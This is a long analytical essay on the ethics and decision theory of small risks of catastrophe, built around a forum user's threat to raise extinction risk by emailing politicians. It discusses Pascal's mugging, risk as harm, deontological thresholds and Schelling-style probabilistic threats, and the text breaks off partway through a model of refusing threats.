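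Nobody will be offered the Pasadena game, so Wilkinson also describes a possible future with the same problem. Life spreads to colonies so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach the others, and each colony may found new ones or die out. Nobody knows whether their inhabitants will be happy or miserable on average. In his model, enormous totals of happiness and misery are unlikely, but their probabilities don't shrink fast enough for an expected value to exist. For anyone who gives this model even the slightest chance of being right and sets no limit on value, every option has an undefined expected value. They can't say that saving a comment is better or worse than deleting it, or even that either option is exactly as good as itself.

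In ordinary expected value theory, we can't cancel out the wildest possibilities, even if they seem equally likely whatever we do, because subtracting one undefined total from another gives no answer. Wilkinson thinks we can make the comparison with a suitable extension of the theory, so he doesn't conclude that we should give up on adding value across people and times. Bounded utility would also avoid the problem, though it has the drawbacks described earlier.

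### How ignorance can bring theories together

Uncertainty about the rest of the world can sometimes make a decision easier. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, uses a modest principle called *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. People who disagree about small probabilities can still agree that choosing a dominated option is irrational.

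Consider a gamble on a coin toss that saves two lives on heads and takes one on tails. It doesn't dominate doing nothing, since doing nothing is certain not to take a life. But suppose you care about the total amount of good in the world and have only a vague idea of what that total is. For any target, heads lifts the total to the target if it would otherwise fall short by two lives or less, and tails drops it below the target if it would otherwise exceed it by less than one life. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so if your idea of the total is vague enough that every value in the two ranges seems about equally likely, the gamble makes the world more likely to reach the target. This is true of every target, so the gamble now dominates doing nothing.

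Tarsney shows that expected value and dominance can nearly agree even when you are only slightly unsure of the world's total. Suppose you are 95% sure of the total to within 500 lives either way, and a gamble has a 50% chance of losing one life. By expected value, the gamble is worth taking if its chance of saving two lives is above 25%. It dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%. The two tests differ more for long shots. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead, expected value requires a chance of only 0.025%, but dominance requires 0.3%, twelve times as high.

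He then compares saving one life for certain with a small chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. If our uncertainty about the world's total spans at least a billion lives, the long shot can dominate only when its probability is above a threshold of roughly one in a billion or less. Even people who dislike expected value may have to choose the long shot above that threshold, though they can refuse it when the probability is far below.

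A deleted comment matters much less than a death, so the threshold is proportionally lower. If the comment is valued at $10 and the death at $14.2 million, the threshold falls from one in a billion to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶. A one-in-a-million risk is more than a billion times higher, so someone who cares about the world's total and would accept that risk to save a comment is choosing a dominated option. Buffon's rule of ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000 would allow that choice. The reader's guess of 10⁻¹⁵ is too close to the threshold for this rough calculation to settle the question.

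### A large danger and a small influence

Critics of work on AI risk often compare it to Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the comparison doesn't fit, because the people raising the alarm think the probability of disaster is "very far from tiny". Most individuals, however, can make only a tiny difference. Carey adds that MIRI had rejected Pascal's mugging as an argument for its work years before Matthews wrote.

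Estimates of the total danger vary widely. In a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median among forecasters with a record of accurate short-term predictions was 1%. Both groups answered before ChatGPT was released, so neither figure reflects later progress in AI.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within 20 years at 20%, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, though he called such numbers "gut feelings". Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful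 risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He warned that "most people could die" and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risks.

These estimates are judgments rather than measurements, and they cover different events over different periods. But mistakes matter less when the number is large. If Hinton's 20% is ten times too high, the risk is still 2%. By contrast, the estimates of what a few emails could do differed by a factor of a billion.

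The total risk also limits how much influence one person can plausibly have. If the risk of extinction were only 0.001%, an act that added one in a million would account for a tenth of it. If the risk is 20%, the same act accounts for only 1/200,000 of it. Suppose that ten of those twenty percentage points depend on what 100,000 researchers, executives and officials do over their careers. Each person's equal share would be one in a million over a whole career, which is as much as waitingforgodel claimed to have added by email in twenty minutes.

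## Is making a disaster slightly more likely a way of harming people?

Several commenters on *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* accepted waitingforgodel's figure and called the emails murder. One wrote "you just killed ~6,790 people (on average)". The figure was almost certainly far too high, but if it was right, did the emails kill anyone?

They almost certainly harm nobody, because on the same numbers there is a 99.9999% chance that they kill nobody. The 6,790 are expected deaths rather than actual ones, and nobody could list the victims.

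The difference between causing a disaster and making one slightly more likely affects what other people may do in response. *All of waitingforgodel's Comments + Replies*, a LessWrong page, includes an exchange in which one reader gave a 0.01% probability that murder is the best response to some irrational vows. Another compared one death with 6,570 and thought the answer was obvious. If the emails had been about to kill thousands of people, killing the sender might have counted as defending those people. But hardly anyone thinks it is right to kill a person for sending an email that has a 99.9999% chance of hurting nobody.

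The fact that nobody died also doesn't excuse the emails. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single very heavy load crosses it. Without the work, there is a 50% chance that the bridge will fall. She leaves it as it is, and it holds. If only actual results count, she did the right thing, but most people would say she didn't.

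### Is a risk itself a harm?

A risk may harm people even if the bad outcome never happens. The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein defends this view in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), using the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to someone's legitimate interests. She argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and that anyone who puts them at risk therefore makes them worse off.

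If Finkelstein is right, the emails harmed 6.79 billion people, each very slightly. But we can't simply add this harm to the 6,790 expected deaths, because that number is already the sum of those 6.79 billion small risks.

The usual objection to calling this harm is that a risk leaves people exactly as they were if the feared event never happens. Philosophers test this objection with *pure risks*, which never lead to the harm and which the people at risk never learn about. If the catastrophe never happens, the vow's risk was pure for nearly everyone alive in 2010, but not for the forum's readers, who knew about it and could worry.

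In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), Rowe argues that pure risks harm nobody. In one of his examples, a woman aims a revolver at a man on a park bench who doesn't notice her. She thinks one of the six chambers holds a bullet, so as far as she can tell, pulling the trigger has a 1-in-6 chance of killing him. But she has loaded a blank by mistake, so the actual chance is zero, and a probability that exists only in her mind can't make him worse off.

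In another example, the gun holds a real bullet, and a lottery machine with twenty balls will fire it if number 13 comes up. The man now seems to face a 1-in-20 risk, but a perfect predictor foresees that a different ball will come up. Someone who knew this and was looking after the man's interests would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. Rowe concludes that the tumbling balls don't harm the man.

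Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that Rowe misunderstands objective risk, which Stefánsson takes to be the degree of belief that an ideal reasoner would have after learning all the relevant facts. Those facts can matter to people who don't know them, just as hot weather can make a run unsafe whether or not the runner has seen a thermometer. If a perfect predictor can rule out number 13, so can the ideal reasoner, and the man was never at risk. But if perfect prediction is impossible, he may have been at risk, and his guardian might well pay to stop the machine.

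Stefánsson's view answers both of Rowe's examples, but it has a drawback. If everything that happens is predictable in principle, every danger that never materialized had a probability of zero all along, and no pure risk ever harmed anyone. If some events are truly unpredictable, pure risks can be harms, but people will hardly ever know whether they have suffered one. The one-in-a-million figure in the vow was only waitingforgodel's estimate, and the woman's 1 in 6 was also only an estimate. On this view, the emails harmed people only if they actually raised the objective risk.

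In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou reports that most writers on the subject deny that a risk is a harm, but defends the view that an unwanted risk can be one. The question matters in law because courts usually award compensation only for harm. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) argues that if liability requires harm, merely creating a statistical risk should be neither a crime nor grounds for a lawsuit.

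However, an act can wrong people without harming them. Rowe accepts that the woman wrongs the man on the bench, even though her gun could not have hurt him. This is a problem for expected utility as people usually apply it, which counts only deaths as bad. On that approach, a reckless act that happens to hurt nobody has the same outcome as an act that was safe from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that people who believe in rights may regard the two outcomes as different, because the reckless act may have violated someone's rights.

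### How small a risk violates a right?

If people have a right not to be killed, do they also have a right not to face a one-in-a-million chance of being killed? In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick considered questions like this a serious problem for anyone who believes in natural rights.

One could limit the expected harm to each person, so that the worse the harm, the lower its probability has to be. But Nozick found it difficult to imagine any principled way of drawing the line. In the tradition he has in mind, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. If the limit is a penny and a death is valued at $14.2 million, any risk of death above about 1 in 1.4 billion violates a right. The vow exceeds this limit by a factor of 1,420, but the risks of ordinary life may not be far below it. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* puts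 the risk that making toast will start a fire and kill someone else at something like one in billions, and nobody has a right that other people give up toast.

He also considered allowing risky acts if the person who commits them pays compensation. Paying only the people who get hurt would be simpler than paying everyone at risk, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Paying everyone at risk would have cost waitingforgodel about $96 billion per deletion at American prices.

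Nozick compares trains with Russian roulette. Suppose someone forces passers-by to play with a gun that has enough chambers to make the game no more dangerous to them than a passing train. A society might still allow trains and forbid the game, because only trains are valuable enough to justify the risk. If that is right, whether a risk is acceptable doesn't depend only on the probability of harm.

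Hansson thinks that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. Without exceptions, the right would forbid anyone to drive in a town where other people live. He looks for the exceptions by proposing a rule, finding a fault in it and trying again.

The first rule allows any risk that brings a greater benefit to somebody. Hansson illustrates what is wrong with this kind of reasoning with a gas leak at a factory. One repairman can stop the leak, but he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes. The alternative is to release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbors a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

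A second rule allows a risk only if it benefits the person who bears it. This would forbid driving, since a stranger's trip to work doesn't benefit pedestrians. But those pedestrians gain from being allowed to drive themselves. They may also live near a factory whose products they never use, while buying things from another factory that endangers somebody else. So Hansson allows risks that are part of a social system of risk-taking from which each person benefits. He also requires the system to be fair, since otherwise a lower class could do all the dangerous work in return for being slightly better off than they would be outside society.

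The vow fails this test badly. Letting everyone drive leaves most people better off, even though some will die on the roads. But if everyone may add one in a million to the risk of extinction whenever a moderator annoys them, humanity will probably not last long, since a million such acts give a 63% chance of extinction. Waitingforgodel could reply that the vow was meant to reduce the total risk and so benefit everyone. Even if that was true, waitingforgodel made a private decision about everybody's safety without being given that power by any fair system.

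Hansson's rule explains much better than a numerical limit why driving is acceptable. But it doesn't remove the need for numbers, because we still have to estimate whether a system's benefits to each person outweigh its risks. It also works poorly for people who die before they can benefit. Nozick made this point about a similar proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried, in which people agree to let one another impose the normal risks of life. A child who dies in a road accident has gained nothing comparable from the arrangement, and the same would be true of every child if humanity went extinct.

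### Two skiers and an absolute prohibition

Some moral theories hold that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, whatever the consequences. Such a theory needs a rule for cases where we are not sure whether an act will kill an innocent person. It can't forbid every act that carries some risk of this, since even driving a friend to the airport carries some. It also can't forbid only acts that are certain to kill, because then the prohibition would almost never apply.

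The natural answer is a threshold, such as forbidding any act with more than a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule. In 2006, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that thresholds lead to contradictory advice. In their example, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop a skier only by shooting him. You believe you should shoot a deliberate killer but must never shoot someone who doesn't know what he is doing, and you can't tell which kind either skier is.

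Suppose the threshold is 10%, and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either skier alone, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so you may not shoot both. Judging each shot separately would let you shoot both, but it would still forbid hitting both with a single bullet, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

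The main reply, suggested by Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch in 2008, is to apply the threshold to each potential victim separately. Neither skier has more than an 8% chance of being an innocent victim, so you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. This solves the original case, but the problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. As the philosopher Michael Huemer objected, the reply also favors spreading risk over many people. With a 10% threshold, it would be better to give each of 1,000 people a 9% chance of death, which would kill about 90 of them, than to give one person an 11% chance.

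In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to show that a threshold need not be arbitrary, using stochastic dominance, the principle he also applies to long shots. In his example, you have tickets to a big game but vaguely remember promising to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Keeping a promise is assumed to be better than any pleasure, and breaking one worse than any boredom. If there is a 50% chance that you promised, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, so you should paint. If the chance is lower, the game is more likely than painting to be at least as good as a pleasant afternoon, so painting no longer dominates.

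Dominance gives a threshold of 50% that doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but 50% is far too high when lives are at stake. Dominance alone would not rule out a game of Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of killing a stranger.

All of these thresholds permit the vow. Because everyone shares the same risk, the chance that the emails kill a particular person and the chance that they kill anyone at all are both one in a million. That is a thousandth of a 0.1% threshold, whether the threshold applies to each person or to the whole act. Since these thresholds don't depend on how many people would die, a theory that started by forbidding the killing of even one innocent person permits a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

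One can avoid this by representing the prohibition with utilities. In an example from the encyclopedia, the good of saving lives can never exceed 100, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person has a disutility of 1,000. Killing one person for certain is then always wrong, but a risk of up to 10% of killing someone can be acceptable if it saves enough people. If the disutilities of separate killings add up, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 6.79 billion people has an expected disutility of 6.79 million, so no amount of good could justify the vow, not even the larger reduction in existential risk that waitingforgodel hoped for. But the same numbers would forbid any act with more than about a 1-in-68-billion chance of killing everyone, even one likely to save a billion lives.

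### Driving, dice and emails

The prohibition applies only if sending the emails would count as killing people. Comparing three acts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing one stranger's death helps show what matters besides probability. One person drives to work. Another rolls six ten-sided dice, planning to murder the stranger if they all show zero. A third emails politicians about a law because it might lead to the stranger's death.

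| Act | What the person wants | Does it help people at risk if everyone may do this? | Who must act before the stranger dies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | To get to work | Yes | Nobody else |
| Dice | To kill, if the dice say so | No | The person who rolled them |
| Emails | To make a death more likely | Only as part of a general right to lobby | Politicians, and perhaps others |

Their intentions differ most clearly if we imagine removing the danger. The driver would be delighted to have a car that couldn't hurt anyone. Waitingforgodel was "not happy about it either", but harmless emails would have been useless, because they were meant to raise the risk. The person with the dice has already decided to kill if the roll comes out a certain way. The emails fall between the other two cases, since the sender intends to endanger people but doesn't intend anyone to die.

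The people in danger might face the same risk whatever the sender intended, since someone who sincerely believed in the same law might send the same emails. A person who cares only about outcomes will say that the two acts are equally bad and that the intention tells us only about the sender's character. Hansson disagrees. He thinks that a moral judgment about risk should consider who creates it, what they intend and whether the people affected have agreed. This fits the way most people react to the dice, which are no more dangerous than the drive. Intention also helps predict what someone will do next, because a sincere supporter would stop on learning that the law was dangerous, whereas the danger was waitingforgodel's reason to continue.

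For the emails to cause extinction, politicians would also have to pass the law, and somebody would have to build the AI. The one-in-a-million figure already includes the chance that the politicians say no, so these choices don't lower the risk any further, but they do affect who is to blame. If the politicians knew that the law could lead to extinction and passed it anyway, most of the blame would be theirs. But waitingforgodel chose a law that conservatives would find easy to endorse, and the plan worked best if they didn't see the danger. In that case, most of the blame would stay with waitingforgodel for steering them into the mistake.

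One reader noticed a weakness in the plan. Waitingforgodel had publicly called the law a terrible idea, and the reader thought a law had far less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing when its only advocate had said this. If so, the emails could not have raised the risk of extinction by one in a million. Being honest about the danger would have given the politicians a real choice and removed most of the risk.

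With equal stakes, then, the emails seem worse than the drive but less bad than the dice. But the vow endangered 6.79 billion people. Even if murderous intent makes the dice a million times worse than equally dangerous emails, the vow would still be 6,790 times as bad as rolling the dice for one stranger's life, provided that wrongs to different people add up.

### "Well within my legal rights"

waitingforgodel responded to the talk of murder by pointing out that the vow involved only things "well within my legal rights". Replying to another critic, waitingforgodel said that the country's laws gave people a right to tell Christians and Republicans about a law they might like, "for whatever reason I want", and argued that this was legitimate authority by definition.

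This is probably correct as a claim about the law, and there is a good reason for the law to protect people who lobby with bad motives. If officials could punish people for their reasons for writing to a politician, nobody could safely write to one. A general right to lobby is the sort of system Hansson describes, since it exposes everyone to the risk of bad laws and benefits nearly everyone in return. This is a strong reason not to stop the emails by force.

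Having a legal right to do something doesn't make it morally acceptable. Breaking a promise to visit a dying parent is legal, for example. The right to lobby protected waitingforgodel from punishment by the state but not from criticism, and every reader was equally free to write to the same politicians and argue against the law.

Legality does help the defence in another way. Governments try to forbid acts that are likely to kill thousands of people, so the fact that an act is legal is some evidence that it isn't that dangerous. One reader was angry at first, assuming that nobody could raise existential risk by one in a million without committing a major crime or abusing political office. On learning that the plan was only to send emails, the reader wrote, "I guess that's your right." The emails are easiest to excuse if they had almost no effect, but waitingforgodel would not have welcomed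 that defence, because it implies that the moderator had little reason to fear them.

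## How does a threat of a small chance of disaster work, and should its target give way?

The vow was meant to change a moderator's behavior. If it had worked perfectly, Yudkowsky would have stopped deleting comments and waitingforgodel would never have sent an email. Nuclear strategists had worried about such threats since the 1950s, because a country that carried out a nuclear threat could expect to be destroyed too. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave two reasons for making a *probabilistic threat*, which is a threat to create a chance of harm instead of the harm itself. Such a threat can reduce a harm that would be out of proportion to the demand, and people may believe it when they would not believe a threat of certain disaster.

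### Turning a grenade into tear gas

If threats always worked, their size would hardly matter, because the punishment would never have to be inflicted, whereas someone who promises too large a reward has to give it if the promise works. But a threat can fail because the target misunderstands it, is unable to obey, or doesn't mind the punishment.

Schelling imagines a person who wants to threaten someone with tear gas but has only a grenade, which would kill them both. The person can make the threat smaller by threatening only a suitable percentage chance that the grenade will go off.

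To see how large the chance should be, let c be the cost to the target of obeying, L the target's loss if the disaster happens, and p the chance of disaster if the target refuses. By the break-even rule, the target does better to obey if

c < p × L

The threatener needs a second condition. Let g be the gain if the target obeys, M the threatener's own loss in the disaster, and q the chance that the threat fails for some reason unrelated to its size. Making the threat is worthwhile if

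(1 − q) × g > q × p × M

Together, the conditions confine p to a range:

c / L < p < (1 − q) × g / (q × M)

Suppose the person with the grenade wants $100, both people value their lives at $10 million, and there is a 10% chance that the target will refuse regardless. The chance of an explosion must be above 1 in 100,000 for the target to be better off paying, and below 9 in 100,000 for the threat to be worth making. At 2 in 100,000, the threat brings in $90 on average, and the risk to the threatener's own life costs $20 on average. A threat of certain explosion would also bring in $90 but would cost $1 million. If the target were as likely to refuse as to obey, both limits would be 1 in 100,000, and no threat would be worth making.

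One commenter on *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* made a similar case against excessive punishments. The commenter argued that threatening something terrible doesn't guarantee obedience, and that the threatener ends up punishing people because both sides make mistakes and the threatener has to prove the threat is serious.

### When a chance is as frightening as a certainty

For a target who maximizes expected utility, a probabilistic threat is as strong as a direct one when the chance of the disaster times its harm equals the certain harm. Psychohistorian's man with the eight dice imposes an expected loss of about $1,270 per roll, if the driver puts the usual American price on the lives at stake. A vandal who threatened to do $1,270 of damage to the car after every unbuckled trip would give the driver the same reason to buckle up. Both threats are far stronger than they need to be. If the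 driver would pay ten cents to avoid fastening the belt, the man could add five more dice and the expected loss, 16 cents, would still be enough to make buckling up worthwhile.

This equivalence can fail because people do not respond to risks in proportion to their probability. The shock experiment suggests that a small chance of something dreadful may frighten them more than its expected harm warrants. But a driver who follows Buffon's rule of ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000 would fear the vandal and not the dice.

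The two threats may also differ for the person making them. Schelling notes that halving the probability of a shared disaster halves each side's expected loss, but reducing the size of the harm may not necessarily reduce both losses equally. The vandal risks a fine, while the man with the dice risks life in prison.

The driver also learns much more by defying the vandal than by defying the man with the dice. If the driver leaves the belt off and the car stays intact, the vandal was bluffing. If the driver defies the man with the dice and nothing happens, the driver has learned almost nothing about whether the threat was real, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. Long odds therefore make it harder to catch a bluffer, and harder for a sincere threatener to prove that the threat is real.

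### Rocking the boat

Reducing the chance of disaster does not make a threat believable. Once the target has refused, the person with the grenade can no longer get the $100, and creating a 2-in-100,000 chance of an explosion would only bring them an expected loss of $200, so a target who works this out will refuse.

Schelling's solution is to leave the outcome partly outside the threatener's control. If two people share a rowing boat and one threatens to capsize it unless the other rows, the other won't believe the threat. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, because it might tip over even though neither of them wants it to. Schelling likewise thinks of the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper, where a leader may slip and drag the adversary down too, rather than a cliff edge where a leader can decide whether to jump.

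This gave him a new explanation of what American troops were doing in Western Europe. Moscow might doubt that Washington would deliberately start a nuclear war over a Soviet attack. But once the two armies were fighting, a false alarm, a panic or a misread order could have started one anyway. Such a threat is also less dangerous if it fails. If a government threatens a 5% chance of all-out war and its opponent goes ahead regardless, the government still has a 95% chance of avoiding the war.

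A threat meant to prevent an action need not be carried out unless the target acts, but a threat meant to force an action often has to start causing harm before the target complies. Schelling describes a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun. The driver speeds up until a fatal crash is a real possibility, and will slow down only after the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. If the car were perfectly safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to crash at 60, the driver could not make this kind of threat. The risk also has to be small enough to bear while the hitchhiker thinks it over. A 1% weekly risk of disaster adds up to almost 10% over ten weeks and 41% over a year.

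### The person who still has to choose

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott object that this account leaves out the leader's decision. Unless someone has built a machine that retaliates automatically, a leader must still decide how to respond to an accident, and a rational leader would not choose mutual destruction. If both sides know this, it is unclear why an accident should frighten either of them.

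They answer that leaders have emotions and that nobody can be sure how another person will react under stress. They identify three sources of danger: accidents that a leader may overreact to, the leader's own imperfect self-control, and the actions of people the leader can't control. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 involved more than one of these. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Each event put a frightened or angry person in a position to make a bad decision, though neither forced anyone to launch a missile.

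This repair to the theory is convincing, but it makes probabilistic threats less attractive, because anger can push the target into refusing a demand that it would be sensible to accept. In the formula above, that raises q, the chance of failure, and so lowers the largest risk worth threatening. In the forum dispute, one reader warned both sides that tempers were running high.

A shared risk can weaken the threatener in another way. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) models a defender who holds some territory and a challenger who wants it. The defender first chooses how strongly to arm, which sets its chance w of winning an ordinary war. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and the defender decides whether to fight. Neither would start a nuclear war on purpose over this territory, but the longer they fight, the more likely an accidental one becomes.

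To keep the challenger away, the defender must make war unattractive to the challenger while remaining willing to fight. If the two sides have the same stakes and costs, these conditions are

w ≥ αv / (c + nN) and w ≥ 1 − αv / (c + nN)

Here v is the value of the territory, c is the monthly loss from ordinary fighting, n is the monthly rate of accidental nuclear war, and N is the loss such a war would cause. The number α is larger when ordinary wars end sooner. The table uses invented values, with αv set to 6 and c set to 10.

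| Expected nuclear loss per month (nN) | w that puts the challenger off | w at which the defender will fight | w needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% | 70% |

A little nuclear risk lets the defender deter the challenger with a weaker army. More risk makes both sides less willing to fight, so the defender then needs a stronger army to make its threat credible. Schram finds that extra risk tends to help deterrence when both sides value the territory highly, as with West Germany during the Cold War, and to undermine deterrence when neither side values the territory much.

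Defending a forum comment matters far less than defending West Germany. The vow relied on Yudkowsky's concern about extinction. If waitingforgodel had been equally concerned, and had seen no other benefit in the vow, it would have been absurd to send even one email to defend a comment. Yudkowsky could reasonably have expected such a person to back down.

### Small threats that bear repeating

In the eighteenth century, the French diplomat d'Eon de Beaumont had letters about Louis XV's secret plans to invade Britain, and demanded money and permission to stay in London. Publishing all the letters would have made d'Eon a hated traitor in both countries, so the French court saw little reason to pay. D'Eon then published a pamphlet containing a few fragments and hints from them. Each hint did a little damage and carried some risk for d'Eon, but more could follow, and France agreed to the demands.

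*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) uses this story to illustrate a model of blackmail. An aggressor demands ongoing payments from a victim, and neither can commit to future behavior. If the aggressor can only threaten a war that would hurt both sides, the victim pays nothing, because the aggressor will always prefer peace when the time comes to attack.

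The result changes if the aggressor can take a visible step that has only a small chance of leading to war. Suppose the aggressor would lose 100 in a war, the step has a 1% chance of causing one, and the future payments are worth 5. Suppose also that the victim will never pay again if the aggressor doesn't punish a refusal. Taking the step then carries an expected loss of 1 and preserves payments worth 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 on average, so the aggressor has good reason to take it even after a refusal. Schwarz and Sonin show that an aggressor in this position may be able to extract nearly as much as the victim would lose in a war.

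The model has several equilibria, meaning sets of plans in which neither side would gain by changing its own. In one, the victim never pays and the aggressor never takes the step, since neither side expects that doing so would achieve anything. In another, the victim suspends payments for a month every year, the aggressor takes the step, and the payments resume. Each side does what the other expects, yet they risk war every year. The outcome depends on expectations, which is one reason a reputation for refusing could be valuable.

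Schwarz and Sonin assume that both sides can see every risky step. That holds for people in a rocking boat, who can feel it move. But Yudkowsky could not see an email arrive in a politician's inbox, let alone a one-in-a-million rise in the risk of extinction.

### How well was the vow designed?

In one respect, the vow fits Schelling's second idea well. Sending an email is easy, so it was believable that waitingforgodel would do it, and what happened afterwards depended on other people. waitingforgodel would also act only after the moderator did, and so did not have to create any risk in advance. waitingforgodel answered "Sadly no" when asked whether there was any chance of reconsidering.

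The threat was badly calibrated as an incentive. Waitingforgodel chose an increase of 0.0001%, or one in a million, to cancel the reduction in risk that Yudkowsky supposedly expected from censoring. But if the two amounts were equal, then c = p × L, and Yudkowsky would have had no more reason to leave a comment up than to delete it. To change his behavior, the threatened increase had to be larger than the reduction he expected. Once waitingforgodel conceded that the deleted post gave no figure for that reduction, nobody could tell whether it was. A moderator who thought that a deletion reduced the risk by three in a million would still have expected a net reduction of two in a million from deleting.

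Yudkowsky may not have been making this calculation. He wrote in the same thread that he had deleted the original post on the banned subject "strictly to protect readers". A vow designed to cancel one motive won't necessarily be the right size to cancel another. One reader was also unsure whether Yudkowsky had seen the vow before the quarrel, and a threat cannot influence someone who doesn't know about it.

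Waitingforgodel could also have carried out the threat by mistake. Waitingforgodel admitted that it was sometimes hard to tell whether a moderator or the author had removed a comment, and promised to err on the side of caution. A mistake would have exposed the whole world to added risk over a deletion that Yudkowsky never made.

The formula for the range of p also shows why people who care about everyone are easy to threaten. At American prices, the break-even probability of extinction for a $10 nuisance is about 1 in 10 quadrillion, so any believable threat above that would sway a moderator who counts everyone's death. A selfish threatener who values only one life, gains $10 from success and thinks the threat has an even chance of failing could threaten a chance of up to 7 in 10 million without expecting to lose by it. That is almost seven billion times the moderator's break-even probability,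 because the moderator counts everyone's death and the threatener counts only one.

Waitingforgodel was not selfish in this way and defended the vow as a net reduction in risk. But a moderator can't easily tell a sincere altruist from someone who has noticed how little it takes to coerce altruists.

### Fines, laws and blackmail

Laws routinely rely on probabilistic threats. If a pirate is fined $500 for one in every 50 albums, the expected fine is $10 an album, roughly what an album costs, even though a $500 fine for pirating one album sounds harsh. So a threat is not wrong merely because it involves chance.

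Waitingforgodel counted the vow as a rule like this one, arguing that blackmail is "fundamentally a single shot game". But d'Eon could keep hinting indefinitely, and a gangster who collects protection money every Friday at a published rate changes shopkeepers' incentives for as long as a law would.

A commenter proposed four better tests.

| Test | Ordinary fines | The vow |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | The penalty roughly fits the offence | Thousands of expected deaths for a deleted comment |
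| Targeting | The offender pays | Everyone in the world shares the risk |
| Authority | Law and custom say who may impose them | One forum user decides |
| Accountability | Voters can replace the legislators | Nobody can overrule the user |

The commenter explained that conventions about authority exist because threats are dangerous, since somebody may carry them out and people who feel threatened tend to make threats of their own. Forum moderators pass the last two tests well enough, because everyone understands that they control what appears on the site, and members who dislike their decisions can leave together. Another commenter suggested ridiculousness as a fifth test.

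In reply, waitingforgodel argued that the threat had to be large enough to cancel Yudkowsky's motive. That is a reason to think the threat might work, but it doesn't make the punishment proportionate to deleting a comment. Waitingforgodel agreed that narrow targeting was preferable, but denied that telling people about a law was comparable to taking hostages. Waitingforgodel also cited the legal right to lobby as a source of authority, but that right doesn't give anyone authority over what a private website publishes.

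Waitingforgodel had a much better threat available. The planned website for republishing deleted comments would have frustrated the moderator directly, without adding to anyone's risk of death from a bad law. One of the harshest critics said it would be legitimate to threaten to repost the material elsewhere or to leave the forum. Yudkowsky believed the material could hurt people, so he would not have considered the website harmless, but most readers would surely have preferred it to the emails.

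The tests for authority and accountability also help a target decide which demands to obey. A driver who obeys the seat-belt law doesn't encourage neighbors to start issuing fines. But anybody can send emails, so if Yudkowsky had given way, another user might have threatened to raise the risk of extinction whenever he left dangerous material up. He could not have satisfied both users.

### Giving way once

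A target that considers a single threat by itself will often calculate that giving way is better. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) analyzes a threat against the owner of a validator, a computer whose owner has put down a deposit to help run the Ethereum cryptocurrency. An attacker who has gained control of the validator demands a ransom and threatens to trigger a penalty that destroys part of the deposit. If the attacker would gain something from the penalty but more from the ransom, both the threat and the promise to let the victim go are credible. In the only equilibrium, the attacker demands the most the victim would rationally pay, and the victim pays it.

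Carrying out a threat of disaster usually gains the threatener nothing, which makes the threat less credible. *Kidnapping Model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) builds on a game that the economist Reinhard Selten devised in 1976. Killing the hostage doesn't improve the kidnapper's position, but Selten still assumed that the threat had some credibility. A family would be unwise to assume that the kidnapper will act rationally when a relative's life is at stake.

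Someone who accepted the vow's figure would have even more reason to pay, since a $10 nuisance is trivial beside 6,790 expected deaths. But several readers worried about future threats. One thought any settlement would signal weakness to future trolls. Another wrote that the right response was to "ignore future silly persons, and hence the present silly person".

### Refusing as a policy

A simple model shows when that advice is right. Let R be the expected loss when somebody carries out a threat, which is the chance of catastrophe times its disutility. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat with probability s. If the target yields, the target loses c and the present threat ends, but k further threats follow. The target loses another c to each of these, and each has a probability f of being carried out anyway.

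- Refusing costs s × R.
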